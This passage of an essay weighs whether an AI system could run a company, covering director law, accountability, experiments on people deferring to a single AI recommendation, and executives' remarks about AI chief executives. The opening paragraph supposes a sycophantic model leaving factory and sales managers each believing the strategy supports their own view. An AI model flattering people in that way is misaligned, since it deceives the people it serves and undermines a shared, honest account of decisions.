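Another advantage Gans sees for AI is that it could explain the plan to every manager at once and answer their questions, whereas a chief executive cannot meet them all. This would help if the AI gave everyone the same account. But a sycophantic model might leave factory and sales managers each thinking that the strategy supported their own view.

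### Who answers for the result

Company law already requires some directors to be human. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person and allows other companies to fill the remaining seats. An AI system is neither a person nor a company, so it cannot be a director in either place. But a chief executive does not have to be a director. A human board could let an AI make most executive decisions, though the directors would keep their legal duties.

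In the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, Aaron Chatterji makes an argument for human accountability that does not depend on these rules. He points out that a strategist also has to check the analysis, win over other executives and answer for whether the strategy works. When a strategy fails, shareholders can question a chief executive, dismiss her and sometimes sue her. They can stop using an AI system, but there is no known sense in which this holds it to account. By contrast, the company owes creditors and customers the same whether a person or a machine made the choice.

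Having something to lose also helps a leader persuade. A founder who puts her savings into a company gives investors a reason to think she believes in it. An AI can't give them that reason, however good its argument, because it has no savings to lose. Its owner could put up money instead, but investors would then be judging the owner's commitment.

Accountability can make a decision better or worse. Someone who may lose her job over a choice has a reason to check the figures and keep watching after the announcement, but also to do what everyone else is doing. The economist John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. Fear of embarrassment can also make her reject a bold product that is better by her own values, as in the earlier example. Accountability can therefore discourage the non-consensus choices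 a company may need, unless the person also gains a lot from success, as a founder with a large shareholding does.

One reply to Chatterji, which he accepts, is that law and custom can change. Legislatures already let companies own property and be sued, and they could create a similar status for an AI system backed by insurance. A second reply is that the human signature may become a formality, since chief executives routinely answer for choices they did not make. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman says he used to spend much of his time on OpenAI's products and has handed that work to a colleague who is much better at it. He could answer for an AI's choices in the same way.

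A colleague who recommends a strategy answers for her work along with the person who approves it, whereas only the approver answers for an AI's recommendation. If he can't assess that recommendation, his signature identifies someone to blame without improving the decision. British law offers some protection against this, since the Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment. A director who approved whatever a model proposed could breach that duty, but a court would find it hard to tell real agreement from habitual approval.

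### Deferring to a single answer

In his contribution to the debate, James Evans describes experiments he conducted with Lai and others (2025), which suggest that habit is a danger. People had to tell true information from false when all of it was new to them. Those who received one credible-sounding recommendation from an AI tool tended to adopt it with little thought, and they felt confident but did poorly.

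The researchers then gave the AI an opinion, either for or against the user's initial position. People did much better, although they felt less sure of themselves. In another version, two AIs argued in front of the user, one for the user's view and one against it. People again judged the information better, and their confidence was closer to their performance. Evans's essay gives no figures for the size of these improvements. Unlike a board's choice of direction, the task also had right answers. The result is better evidence that opposition makes people think than that it leads them to a good strategy.

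Evans objects that commercial AI systems "effectively replace the user" by generating several perspectives, selecting one, and presenting it as a polished recommendation. He would rather show boards the disagreement and let them take part in it. He cites research by Eisenhardt and co-authors, who found that successful top management teams keep arguing about substance while avoiding personal friction. He also cites Burgelman's finding that companies renew their strategy through internal projects that compete with the official one.

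Evans also worries that management could narrow over the longer term. When developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models, rare and unexpected results disappear first. He thinks the same can happen in management if scholars draw principles from successful companies, new companies follow those principles, and scholars then study the new companies. A single AI recommendation based on such principles would be unlikely to favour an unusual plan, whereas an adviser instructed to argue for the plan would at least give the board its best case.

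Evans wants more argument, while Gans's model rewards agreement. A company can have both if the argument comes first. The battery maker's directors could have one system argue for the truck market and another for home storage, then choose one and announce it. That order is harder to keep once the decision is made, because staff can put the same question to the same systems the next morning and get a good case against it. A leader who has just heard that case may also sound less certain when she asks investors for money.

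### What chief executives have said and done

Fortune (2023) reported that Emmett Shear, who became OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, thought much of a chief executive's job does not require uniquely human skills. It also reported a forecast by the economist Anton Korinek that machines would eventually be able to do everything chief executives do.

Altman went further in his October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, saying "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen suggested handing over just a department, Altman replied that he meant the whole company. He expected AI to do most of the work of running a sizeable division within a few years. He uses the idea as a thought experiment, asking what would have to change for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that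 superintelligence would at some point do the job better than any executive, "certainly me" (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*). He thought early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

By July, Altman sounded different about the idea of an AI CEO. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* reports that he said on a podcast that month that people want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and "don't really want an AI CEO". He added that people are very good at a kind of judgment that AI systems seem to struggle with, and that the world may need a new word for it.

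The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In 2025 Altman had already said that people trust other people more than AI, even when this is irrational, and had imagined staying on as the public face while an AI made the decisions. What people want from a chief executive affects whether they would accept an AI in the role. The real change in his position is his remark about the quality of judgment, though he was giving his impression rather than measured results.

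His interests make both statements hard to weigh. The Next Web points out that a reassuring message about human workers suits a company whose products are blamed for job cuts. In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, Rogelberg (2026) likewise connects the softer predictions about employment from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with their plans to take their companies public. But the bolder predictions also advertised their companies' products.

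Sam Altman let an AI answer his emails and his messages on Slack, an office chat service, with each reply labelled as coming from "Sam's AI". He pulled back almost immediately. He described the experiment at a conference in Sydney in May, according to Small (2026) in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*. According to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, he stopped because he did not want to give up dealing with people, and the quality of the replies had little to do with it. This is one man's preference, but it shows that a chief executive may keep a task that a machine can do well enough.

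There is less evidence about other company heads. Brady (2026), in *CEOs are still betting on the leadership trait AI can't replace*, describes a September gathering at which chief executives honoured Wendell Weeks, head of the glassmaker Corning. The praise convinced her that his ability to inspire loyalty and respect mattered more than his technical skill. The meeting was off the record, and executives have an obvious reason to value the qualities they themselves provide.

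Some large companies have used AI to remove layers of management and merge departments. At the drug company Moderna, Angelo reports, one executive now oversees both human resources and technology. Changes like this can leave more decisions with fewer people without giving those decisions to a machine. Even OpenAI was slow to reorganise its office work. Altman told Cowen in 2025 that the company was "very far" from having AI agents settle most routine matters among themselves and refer only the rest to people. He said OpenAI had not tried to build such a system because people get stuck in their ways, and he did not blame the models.
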